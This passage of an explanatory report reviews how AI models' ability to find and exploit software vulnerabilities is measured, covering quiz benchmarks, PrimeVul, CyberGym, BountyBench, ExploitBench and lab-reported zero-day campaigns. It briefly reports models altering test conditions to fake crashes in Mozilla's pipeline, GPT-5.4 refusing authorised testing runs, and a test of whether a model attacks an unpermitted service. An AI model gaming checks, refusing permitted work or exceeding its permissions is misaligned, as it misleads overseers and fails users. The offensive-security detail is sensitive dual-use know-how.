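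The developers also ran their training on the finished Qwen3-8B to see how much the starting point mattered. This second strict comparison gave much the same result. Root cause mapping rose from 53.5% to 72.2%, while the step-by-step score on PrimeVul fell from 13.6% to 10.4%. That drop is also within the margin of error, but there is no sign of an improvement to match the 19-point gain in root cause mapping.

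The gains on immediate answers are larger. MiST-8B got 10.3% of the pairs right and Qwen3-8B only 2.2%. Security training may have taught the model to notice some of the differences between vulnerable and fixed code, or it may only have made the model less inclined to give every function the same answer. By the formula above, a model that can't tell the versions apart would score 2.2% if it called about 98% of functions vulnerable, and 10.3% if it called about 88% of them vulnerable. The share of pairs that each model got exactly backwards would help decide between these explanations, because a model that can't tell the versions apart gets as many pairs backwards as right, while one that has learned some of the differences gets more right. The paper gives only the share of fully correct pairs.

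All the PrimeVul scores in the table are below the 25% expected from coin tosses, because the models usually gave the same verdict on the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. The scores therefore don't show that the models are worse than chance at judging single functions. Some pairs may also be impossible to judge from one function alone. The developers switched off the models' separate reasoning modes, so the scores probably understate what the models could do with those modes on.

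Two experiments in the paper are more favourable to security training. In the first, the developers put Qwen3-8B-Base through the conversation stage with and without mid-training. With mid-training, the model got 14.0% of pairs right when answering immediately, compared with 2.9% without it, and 18.0% when answering step by step, compared with 14.3%. The first gain could again come from less uniform answers, and the second is within the margin of error, but both favour mid-training.

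The second experiment trained the finished models further on PrimeVul's training examples. Qwen3-32B improved only slightly, from 4.7% to 5.2% on immediate answers and from 16.4% to 18.2% on step-by-step ones. MiST-32B improved more, from 8.6% to 16.4% and from 15.3% to 21.3%. Both models had the same examples, so the earlier security training seems to have helped MiST learn more from them. This is the best evidence in the paper that the security training helped with code as well as quizzes, although even the highest score is below 25%.

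It is harder to tell which part of the training helped. The material included some vulnerable functions with their fixes, although the developers removed those whose fixes appear in PrimeVul's test. A model might learn to judge code from these functions alone, with no help from the articles on attack techniques. Retraining without the code samples would show how much the prose contributes. The developers describe their results as evidence of better security knowledge and structured analysis, not as a direct measure of readiness for live security work.

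### Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage

Other developers have made broader claims based on narrower tests. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is Llama 3.1-8B trained further on security text, and its developers claim that it matches the much larger Llama 3.1-70B on certain security tasks. Suryanto and colleagues trained RedSage from Qwen3-8B-Base and claim the best results among security models of its size. They ran all of these models through the same nine tests, so we can see where the gains came from. The table shows scores on five of the tests and the average of all nine.

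| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | RedSage-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.2% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 61.1% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 65.8% | 75.4% | 63.5% | 78.4% |
| SecEval | 54.3% | 55.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Statements about CVE records, true or false | 83.7% | 84.4% | 75.1% | 87.2% |
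| Average of nine tests | 75.4% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 84.6% |

The training mostly improved both models' labelling of vulnerability records. Foundation-Sec gained almost 10 points on root cause mapping, gained less than 3 on any other test, and lost about 3 each on SecBench and MMLU's computer security section. RedSage's average rose by nearly 4 points, and 80% of that came from root cause mapping and the true-or-false statements about CVE records. Training on a lot of security documentation could plausibly produce these gains.

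The apparent gain is much larger for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, the version of Foundation-Sec that follows instructions. It averaged 75.4% on the nine tests, 7 points above Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored 65.5% on SecEval, compared with 35.4% for Llama's version. The instruction stage alone is unlikely to have added 30 points' worth of security knowledge, since the base models in the table are just over 1 point apart on SecEval. Llama's version probably often failed to answer in the expected form, a problem that has distorted SecEval scores before.

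None of the nine tests requires a model to find a bug in code, and neither does the exam the RedSage team built. That exam has a category for offensive skills, with questions drawn partly from accounts of how testers broke into practice systems. Nearly all of the exam is multiple choice. The other 240 questions, spread across all the categories, require written answers, which another model grades. These choices are reasonable for a team building a general assistant, but they mean the results can't show whether RedSage is better at finding vulnerabilities than the model it came from.

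*MiST* partly fills this gap, because it reports results for RedSage and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on the same tests as its own models. RedSage scored 20 points higher than Qwen3-8B on root cause mapping. On PrimeVul, RedSage got 1.6% of the pairs right when answering immediately, and Qwen3-8B got 2.0%. When working step by step, they got 14.8% and 13.0%. So, like MiST's own models, RedSage shows a large gain in labelling and little or no gain on code. This comparison has the same flaw as the one for MiST-8B, though, because RedSage also started from the base version of Qwen3-8B.

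Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct got no pairs right when it answered immediately. When it answered step by step on the same functions, it got 17.8% of pairs right, more than any other model from outside the MiST team, including the much larger Qwen3-235B. Either score alone would be misleading. *MiST* didn't test Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on PrimeVul, so we can't tell how much of the 17.8% came from security training.

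### Do quiz scores predict code scores?

Even a strong correlation between quiz scores and code scores across many models could be misleading. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with a model's general ability, and nothing else connects them. The two scores would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the quiz wouldn't help a buyer predict which of two models with equal general ability would do better on code.

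The quiz and code scores in *MiST* don't correlate strongly. Across the 13 models in its main table that come from outside the team, the multiple-choice score from CTIBench correlates with PrimeVul's paired score at about 0.14 for immediate answers and 0.48 for step-by-step ones. The step-by-step correlation is some evidence that quiz scores track code scores, but with only 13 models its 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. It also falls to about 0.3 without Lily-Cyber-7B, which did badly on both tests.

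Comparing versions of one model removes most of the influence of general ability, because size and original training stay the same. MiST-32B's general ability also barely changed, with its average on four non-security tests rising from 89.1% to 90.7%. If security knowledge itself made models better at judging code, the effect should appear in this comparison, but MiST-32B's step-by-step score didn't improve.

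The paper also compares ten versions of MiST-8B, though for a different purpose. The versions shared a starting point and a conversation stage and differed only in their mid-training text, which one version did not have. Their quiz scores range only from 74.1% to 78.9%, but their immediate-answer scores on the PrimeVul pairs range from 2.9% to 14.0%. One version scored 78.3% on the quiz and 5.4% on the pairs, while another scored 76.2% and 11.8%.

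Across the ten versions, the correlation between quiz scores and code scores is about 0.5 for immediate answers and 0.07 for step-by-step ones. Among the 13 outside models, the step-by-step scores were instead the ones that correlated with quiz scores. If quiz knowledge reliably helped models judge code, one would expect it to help with both kinds of answer in both groups. There are too few models to rule out a modest link, and the ten versions' quiz scores are too similar to show what a large difference in knowledge would do.

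Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, report a result more favourable to quizzes. They wrote 11,050 multiple-choice questions covering 345 narrow topics, so that a model's wrong answers show which topics it doesn't know. They then gave models the missing knowledge and retested them on CTIBench and two other existing benchmarks, which belong to a group of tests that typically give the model selected pieces of code. With the added knowledge, models corrected up to 84% of their earlier mistakes.

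This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the information available to the model and measured the effect. It suggests that a detailed quiz can find gaps that matter in practice. But 84% is the best case, and it counts only answers that were wrong before. On yes-or-no questions about code, a model that reversed every answer would correct all its mistakes but also get every previously correct answer wrong. Judging the figure therefore requires knowing how many right answers became wrong, and whether irrelevant text would have corrected nearly as many mistakes. Even if the result holds up completely, it supports using a quiz to decide what a model should look up, and the model's total score is a much cruder guide.

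### False alarms and base rates

Leading models do far better on labelled functions than the small ones in *MiST*, at least on a test that scores each function separately. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on vulnerable and safe functions in C, Java and Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 92.3% of the vulnerable functions but also wrongly flagged 43.1% of the safe ones. Across the six models, the false-alarm rate ranged from 15% to 46%. False alarms were worst in C, where four of the models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable functions by flagging nearly every function.

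A security-trained model from the researchers' own company scored best overall, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. The published rates fit a set of 78 vulnerable and 72 safe functions, so this model raised 7 false alarms and the best of the six general models about 11. That difference of about four functions is far too small to show which model is better. The test also required the exact CWE number, so a model could find a flaw and still get no credit.

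The same researchers built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities and asked the models to find them without seeing the source code. This is closer to discovery, because nobody told the models where to look. The six general models found only 4–8% of the vulnerabilities, or 10–19% with a controllable browser and a professional web-testing tool. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs, which lowers its score without revealing much about its ability. The researchers report that agents following their own structured testing method detected more than 50% per vulnerability family. The method seems to matter a great deal, though a rate per family isn't directly comparable with a share of all 118.

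Low false-alarm rates matter much more in real software than in these tests, because vulnerable functions are rare. Suppose 1 function in 1,000 is vulnerable, and a model detects 80% of vulnerable functions and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. In a program with 100,000 functions, 100 are vulnerable and the model finds 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe functions. Only 80 of its 5,075 alerts, or about 1.6%, are correct.

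In general, if *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a test where half of the functions are vulnerable, the same model would be right in 94% of its alerts. If only 1 function in 1,000 were vulnerable, about one alert in 470 would be correct at the rates Dahiya and colleagues measured for Sonnet 4.6, and about one in 116 at the rates they measured for their own company's model.

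For half of its alerts to be correct, a model with an 80% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. A test with 72 safe functions is too small to establish a rate that low. A model that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of 4%. Showing a rate of 0.08% or lower with 95% confidence would take about 3,700 safe functions without a false alarm.

Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check the alerts. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend between ten and eleven hours for each real vulnerability found. The maintainers of a browser or an operating system might accept that for a serious bug, but a volunteer who looks after a small library in the evenings would soon stop reading the alerts. Reviewers would need far less time if the model had to supply an input that makes the program fail, because a computer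 could then discard most of the false alarms before anyone read them.

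## Benchmarks in which a known bug must be triggered

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 tasks built from real bugs in 188 open-source projects. To get credit, a model must supply an input that makes the program misuse memory, not just say that the code is vulnerable. A computer then runs the program on that input to check whether it does.

These benchmarks grade an answer by running the program instead of comparing the answer with a key, so nobody has to decide which of several CWE labels fits best, and a plausible explanation earns no credit on its own. Mozilla uses the same check when it looks for bugs in Firefox with language models. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead explains that "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". Mozilla still saw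 a few false positives, fewer than 15 in total, mostly because the model had changed some condition to make a bug appear, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing. The check is therefore reliable only if the model can't change the test conditions.

### One task, from description to crash

One CyberGym task uses an old bug in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. The agent was GPT-4.1 working through OpenHands, software that lets a model run commands and read the results. It received the unfixed code and a sentence explaining that the function `ReadMNGImage` doesn't check that one section of an MNG file (an animated image) is at least five bytes long. Heartbleed was also caused by a missing length check.

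1. The agent searched the code for the function's name and read the lines that handle this section of the file.
2. It found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests and examined its bytes to learn the format.
3. It built a tiny MNG file in which the section was empty, and submitted it. Nothing happened, because the code skips an empty section.
4. It added one byte. The program now tried to read five bytes where there was only one, and the sanitizer stopped it and reported the error.

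The input also had to run cleanly on the fixed version, which checks the length first. An input that crashes both versions has probably hit some other bug.

The description gave the agent the first two steps of discovery, as it would for Heartbleed. To reach and trigger the flaw, the agent still had to learn a file format, build a valid file with one defect in it, and interpret a failed attempt. It could retry without penalty for up to 100 rounds, so a CyberGym score doesn't show how many false alarms a model would raise.

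### Where the tasks come from

All the bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has been fuzzing important open-source projects since 2016. When OSS-Fuzz finds a bug, it saves the input that caused the crash and keeps checking whether the bug is still there. Wang and colleagues used these saved inputs to identify the code change that fixed each bug. GPT-4.1 then turned the programmer's note on that change into a description of the bug. The researchers dropped notes that were too vague. People checked 300 tasks and found that this filter was right 96% of the time.

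A typical task has 1,117 files, about 387,000 lines of code and a 24-word description, and the fix changes seven lines in one file. SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark that also uses real software, has 200 tasks from 29 projects.

A fuzzer has already triggered every bug in the benchmark, so the benchmark omits bugs that a fuzzer would never reach but a careful reader might notice. It also omits flaws that don't involve memory. The bugs it includes aren't necessarily easy, though. Wang and colleagues cite research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects, and human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

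CyberGym has four levels of hint. The main task is level 1, and each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What the agent receives besides the unfixed code | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.5% |
| 1 | The description | 9.4% |
| 2 | A record of where the program was when it crashed | 13.1% |
| 3 | The fix and the fixed code | 17.1% |

The level 0 grader compares the unfixed version with the version that fixes one particular bug, so an agent that finds a different bug gets no credit, even though the task resembles discovery. GPT-4.1's result of 3.5% therefore probably understates how often it could find any bug.

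### From about 20% to 84.5%

Later models have surpassed the best results in the CyberGym paper, in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of all the tasks and GPT-5, reasoning at length, solved 22.0% of a random sample of 300. By February 2026, Claude models had doubled their success rate in four months, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai reported 84.5% for its model GLM-5.3, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

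Z.ai's figure isn't strictly comparable with the older ones, because a score depends on the agent software and the budget as well as the model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent programs, which each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. At least one of the four solved 18.4% of the tasks. The model o4-mini did badly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. But differences like these could hardly account for a rise from 22% to 84.5%.

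The newer models must also be solving a harder kind of task. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3% of the tasks for which OSS-Fuzz's saved input was shorter than 10 bytes, but only about one in eight of those with inputs longer than 100 bytes. The longer ones make up 65.7% of the benchmark. Even if GLM-5.3 solved every one of the others, it must have solved at least

(84.5 − 34.3) / 65.7 ≈ 76%

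of the tasks with long inputs, assuming that Z.ai ran the full benchmark.

### How much memory could contribute

Some of these bugs were public years before the models' training cutoffs, so Wang and colleagues compared success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
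| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs. That is reassuring, but the newer groups are small. The margin of error on the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 7 points, more than half its total score. GPT-4.1's drop of 4 points is consistent with memory adding anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points.

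Wang and colleagues also argue that a model can't simply retrieve a solution, because the reasoning needed to build these inputs isn't in public text. The hint levels allow a rough check of this argument. A model that had memorized every fix would have much the same information as an agent at level 3. GPT-4.1 scored about 8 points higher at level 3 than at level 1, so memorizing the fixes would have helped it, but it would still have failed more than four tasks in five. Memorizing the crashing input itself would help far more, and a stronger model might make better use of a memorized fix.

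Splitting the benchmark in the same way probably cannot settle the question for GLM-5.3. Every CyberGym bug was public by 21 April 2025, and the model's training data likely runs past that month, which would leave no newer tasks for the comparison.

### Failed answers that were discoveries

Wang and colleagues re-examined 759 inputs that had failed because they crashed the fixed version of the program. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, the researchers identified nine zero-days that the agents had triggered by accident while trying to reproduce other bugs. These zero-days had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

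Other inputs had triggered the right bug. In 18 cases, the programmers' fix was incomplete, so a correct input also crashed the "fixed" version and got no credit. For these tasks, the researchers replaced that version with a later one that fully fixed the bug.

They then had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any bug. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed zero-days, and GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven. Four of the zero-days were found by both models, so this search added 25 and brought the total to 34.

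GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on CyberGym and in the open search, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. But two models provide only one comparison, and an unrelated test would rank them in the same order half the time. Repeating the open search with ten or more models would test the claim much better.

### What other benchmarks supply

Lunary, a platform for AI developers, once had a bug that let a user delete other people's projects, because the code never checked whether the user had permission. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes this bug among 40 from 25 real systems, for each of which an organisation had paid the finder a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. The researchers had to set up each system and write a working attack by hand. A sanitizer would not detect the Lunary bug, because the program uses its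 memory correctly, so a script checks whether the other user's project has disappeared from the database.

BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a vulnerability. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code, the running system and some user accounts, and must find and demonstrate a flaw. In the Exploit task, it also gets the bounty hunter's report. In the Patch task, it gets the report and must repair the code without breaking anything else.

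The five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the reported bugs and patched between 45% and 90%. At the original bounty values, their successful patches were worth $47,821, but their successful detections were worth only $5,855. Telling the agents the CWE type raised the value of their detections to $10,275. These sums suggest that the agents had much more trouble finding a bug than fixing one that someone had already explained, but the sums aren't success rates, since a single large bounty can outweigh dozens of small ones.

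Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that most benchmarks stop at the crash, although an attacker still has most of the work to do. Their benchmark uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with all its usual defences switched on. The agent receives a description of each bug and the fix. The grader measures how far the agent gets on a ladder of up to 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty lines to running code of its choice. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the agent's program returns it, so a model can't pass just by claiming success.

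The eight publicly available models in the study regularly reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one bug and using OpenAI's agent software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. A benchmark that recorded only crashes would have missed most of that difference.

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitGym, which gives agents even more to start with. They receive an input that already triggers the bug and have to turn it into a working attack.

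| Task | What the agent receives besides the code | What it must produce | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, main task | A description | An input that triggers the bug | The sanitizer, on the unfixed and fixed versions |
| BountyBench, Detect | A running system and accounts | A working attack on any flaw | Runs on unfixed and fixed versions, or failed health checks |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, plus the bounty report | An attack on that flaw | A script written for that flaw |
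| BountyBench, Patch | The same, plus the bounty report | A repair | The known attack fails and the system still works |
| ExploitBench | A description and the fix | As much control as possible | A separate automatic test for each ability |
| ExploitGym | A description and an input that triggers the bug | An attack that runs the agent's own code | A hidden text that only such an attack can reveal, plus an audit by language models |

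Only the Detect task lets the agent choose where to look, but its grader mostly detects flaws for which the researchers have a fixed version. A new vulnerability would count only if the attack also broke one of the automatic health checks, so the grader can miss some real discoveries.

### Reproducing a bug, exploiting a fix and finding something new

Mozilla publishes the source code of its security fixes before it releases the new version of Firefox, so for a time anyone can study the fix for a flaw that most users' browsers still have. Anthropic studied a set of these fixes in June 2026 and found a median gap of 19 days between publication and release.

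*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the gap between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. The model got a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on that version's release date (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The researchers told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet and left it to work alone. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones mattered for security.

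It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. The researchers spent about the same again on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed.

A published fix removes much of the work of finding a bug, because it shows which lines were faulty and what was wrong with them. But the attacker still has to turn the flaw into an attack that works against the browser's defences, which CyberGym doesn't require. A model that can do this is a serious security concern even if it never finds a new bug.

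However, the Epoch study does seem to include some discovery. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the model apparently found itself, since it worked without help. These attacks seem to have shared that flaw, so the six successes aren't independent results. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

A model can be good at finding bugs and poor at exploiting them, or the reverse, and a single score for "hacking ability" would hide the difference. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. But InfoQ (2026) notes that in hundreds of attempts the model turned bugs into working exploits in only two cases, and that these exploits worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. BountyBench's agents could often exploit a flaw when given a report of it, but rarely found one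 without a report.

A low score on CyberGym is better evidence about whether a model can discover bugs than a high score is. A model that can't trigger a bug after reading where it is will probably struggle to trigger one that it first has to find. A high score shows that a model can do the middle steps of discovery, but the model may still read the wrong files or spend days on false leads.

### N-Day-Bench and late disclosure dates

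N-Day-Bench omits the description and uses only recent bugs. According to AI Beat (2026), the company Winfunc Research built it from vulnerabilities disclosed after the tested models' training cutoffs. mufeedvh's launch thread, *N-Day-Bench*, describes three agents. The curator reads the security advisory and writes an answer key. The finder, which is the model under test, can run 24 commands to explore the code and must then write a report without seeing the fix. The judge scores the report without knowing which model wrote it.

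Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 led the April 2026 round with 83.93%, ahead of GLM-5.1 with 80.13%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 79.95%, GPT-5.3 with 77.81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 68.50%. All of these models have since had successors. The benchmark adds new vulnerabilities every month to stay ahead of newer models' knowledge cutoffs, so scores from different months come from different questions.

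These scores are much higher than GPT-4.1's 3.5% on CyberGym without a description. The models are newer, but their final step is also easier because they only have to describe the flaw, not trigger it. This lets N-Day-Bench include bugs that no sanitizer can detect, but it also means that a written answer key and a judge's opinion replace the running program. A judge that reads only the final report can't tell whether the model found the flaw in the code or guessed it from similar projects. Checking the commands the model ran would help, since a report about a file the model never opened is almost certainly a guess.

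False alarms are also poorly tested, because every case comes from an advisory and a model can safely assume the code contains something serious. A model that always reports a vulnerability would never be wrong about whether one exists, although it might describe the wrong one. Adding the fixed version of each project as a separate case, as PrimeVul does with functions, would expose such a model.

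If a bug was disclosed after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorized the advisory or the CVE record. It may still have seen the vulnerable code, and sometimes the fix, because a fix can be public for weeks before the bug is announced, as the Firefox gap shows. Bugs disclosed several months after the cutoff are therefore safer to use than those disclosed just after it. The disclosure date offers no protection if the model can search the web during the test.

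Whatever the bug's date, the model also benefits from being given code that is known to contain a serious bug. The evaluator chose that version of the project because somebody had already found one there. A person searching for unknown bugs has no such assurance and may spend a month on code that has none.

*ZeroDayBench* avoids the dating problem by having agents find and patch 22 novel critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve its tasks on their own. Those models are several releases old, and 22 bugs are too few for a precise score, but the result still contrasts with the 80% scores on N-Day-Bench.

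### What the laboratories report

Developers now present scores from benchmarks like these when they release a model. Wang and colleagues list Claude, Kimi and GLM among the models whose system cards (developers' documents on a model's tests and risks) include CyberGym. Z.ai also reported results for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where the model ranked below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's assessment of its competitor's model, also focuses on whether the model can build complete attacks.

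OpenAI's main published result for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, is a score of 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) also describes a variant that tests whether the agent attacks a service it has no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in at least 99.93% of runs.

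None of the scores highlighted in these accounts comes from a knowledge quiz. System cards usually include more tests than the press covers, so some may still include quizzes, but developers no longer seem to rely on quizzes to show that a model is good at hacking.

ExploitGym scores are hard to interpret without the time limit and the state of the defences. In the benchmark's first results, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 bugs within two hours and 204 within six, but switching on the standard defences cut its total to 45. The benchmark also gives the agent both the bug and an input that triggers it, so GPT-6 Cyber could score 48.5% without finding any bugs itself. OpenAI separately reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux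 kernel.

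## Previously unknown bugs found in live software

A model that finds a zero-day can't have got the bug from a CVE record, because none existed. Ben Asher and colleagues report that many of the bugs Anthropic's Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That code had been public for decades and may well have been in the model's training data, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had described the flaw in writing.

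OpenBSD's developers have since patched the bug, which is good evidence that it was real. Google likewise patched a memory bug that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8 (CVE-2026-15903, severity score 8.8) in mid-July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Cyber* (2026). Maintainers who patch software in response to a report have usually checked it, and they have no reason to exaggerate what a model can do.

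A model's memory of old bugs can still help it find new ones indirectly. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a project to find and fix bugs in open-source software. One of its tools reads old CVE records, extracts the pattern behind each bug, and searches other code for the same mistake. Starting from Heartbleed, such a tool might look for other programs that use a claimed length without checking it. The bugs it finds are new, but the tool gives the model the old records, so they are weaker evidence of what the model would have looked for on its own.

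A confirmed zero-day doesn't show how many attempts failed, whether someone else had already reported the bug, or how much of the work people and other software did.

### Failed attempts

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a zero-day in a file-sharing module of the Linux kernel. He had been testing models on another flaw in the module that he already knew about. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* calls the known flaw a good benchmark because attackers could reach it remotely and spotting it took some reasoning. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. o3 found the zero-day when it read about 12,000 lines of the module's code, and kernel developers have since merged a fix.

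If a model finds a bug with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it finds the bug at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At o3's success rate of 8% per run, the chance of finding the bug at least once is 34% in 5 runs and 95% in 36 runs. o3 can therefore find this bug, but it will probably miss it in a single run. An announcement that mentions only the successful run leaves out the success rate, which a buyer needs to estimate the cost. Heelan had also narrowed the search to 12,000 lines of a kernel that has more than 40 million, so o3 had little to do in choosing where to look.

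Negative results need the same care. In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with largely negative results. This was useful evidence about the models of the time, but o3 would usually have missed Heelan's known bug too in a test with only a few attempts per model. The result is now out of date. By April 2026, Forescout's own researchers were warning companies to prepare for an explosion of vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

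A model's score can depend as much on what counts as a success as on the number of attempts. After Anthropic announced the bugs Mythos Preview had found, the security company Semgrep gave five other models eight attempts each at finding one of the OpenBSD bugs. The prompt included the whole file and told the model to find the vulnerability in it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that no answer was completely correct. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight attempts but making it the main finding in only one. Its score would be 0% if answers had to be completely correct, 12.5% if the right function had to be the main finding, and 100% if naming the function were enough.

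The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers two other studies, which suggest that small open models can reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic published, and that the ability to understand such bugs is therefore widespread. But repeating a published find isn't a second discovery, because whoever does it already knows which bug to look for.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

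In mid-October 2026, OpenAI had agents running on a then-unreleased model search the latest version of the Linux kernel for unknown bugs. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI was mainly looking for privilege escalations, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that such a bug doesn't by itself give anyone access to a computer over the internet.

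*OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI's own summary, which lists 2,308 candidates, 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities and 948 privilege-escalation exploits. Some press counts differ slightly, such as ITPro's 1,726 reproduced vulnerabilities. The table adds intermediate figures from other news reports.

| Step | What the agents did | What was left |
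|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Picked code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines |
| Searching | Looked for possible bugs | 2,308 candidates |
| Reproducing | Tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 vulnerabilities |
| Assessing | Judged what an attacker could gain | 1,238 possible privilege escalations and 313 possible information leaks |
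| Exploiting | Built attacks against a system with its standard protections on | 1,169 working privilege escalations and 291 demonstrated leaks |
| Grouping | Merged attacks that used the same flaw | 948 distinct privilege-escalation bugs |

These steps make up nearly all the work of finding a bug. OpenAI chose the program and the kind of bug, but the agents chose which 7% of the kernel to read. The search took 12 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*.

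The reproduction step removes candidates that only sound plausible. The agents triggered 74.7% of their candidates, a high rate given how rare vulnerable functions are in real code. Some of the other 584 may be real bugs that the agents failed to trigger, although Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls them false positives.

The exploitation step tests whether a bug breaks a security boundary or only crashes the machine. The grouping step then keeps the same flaw from being counted more than once. It removed 221 of the 1,169 attacks (19%), so the earlier totals probably contain duplicates too.

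Nobody knows how many bugs the kernel contains, so the run can't show how many the agents missed. OpenAI could roughly estimate this by collecting the privilege-escalation bugs that other people reported in the same weeks and checking what share its agents had also found.

The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model usage fees, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 bugs. This average is more informative than the cost of one successful attack because it includes the candidates that failed. It excludes the researchers' time and the earlier runs OpenAI used to develop the system. OpenAI compares the cost with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for an attack of this kind. At those prices, the 948 bugs would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. No contest would pay that much for nearly a thousand entries at once, so the comparison is a better guide to how scarce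 such attacks used to be than to what these bugs are worth.

### Twenty attacks that used the wrong bug

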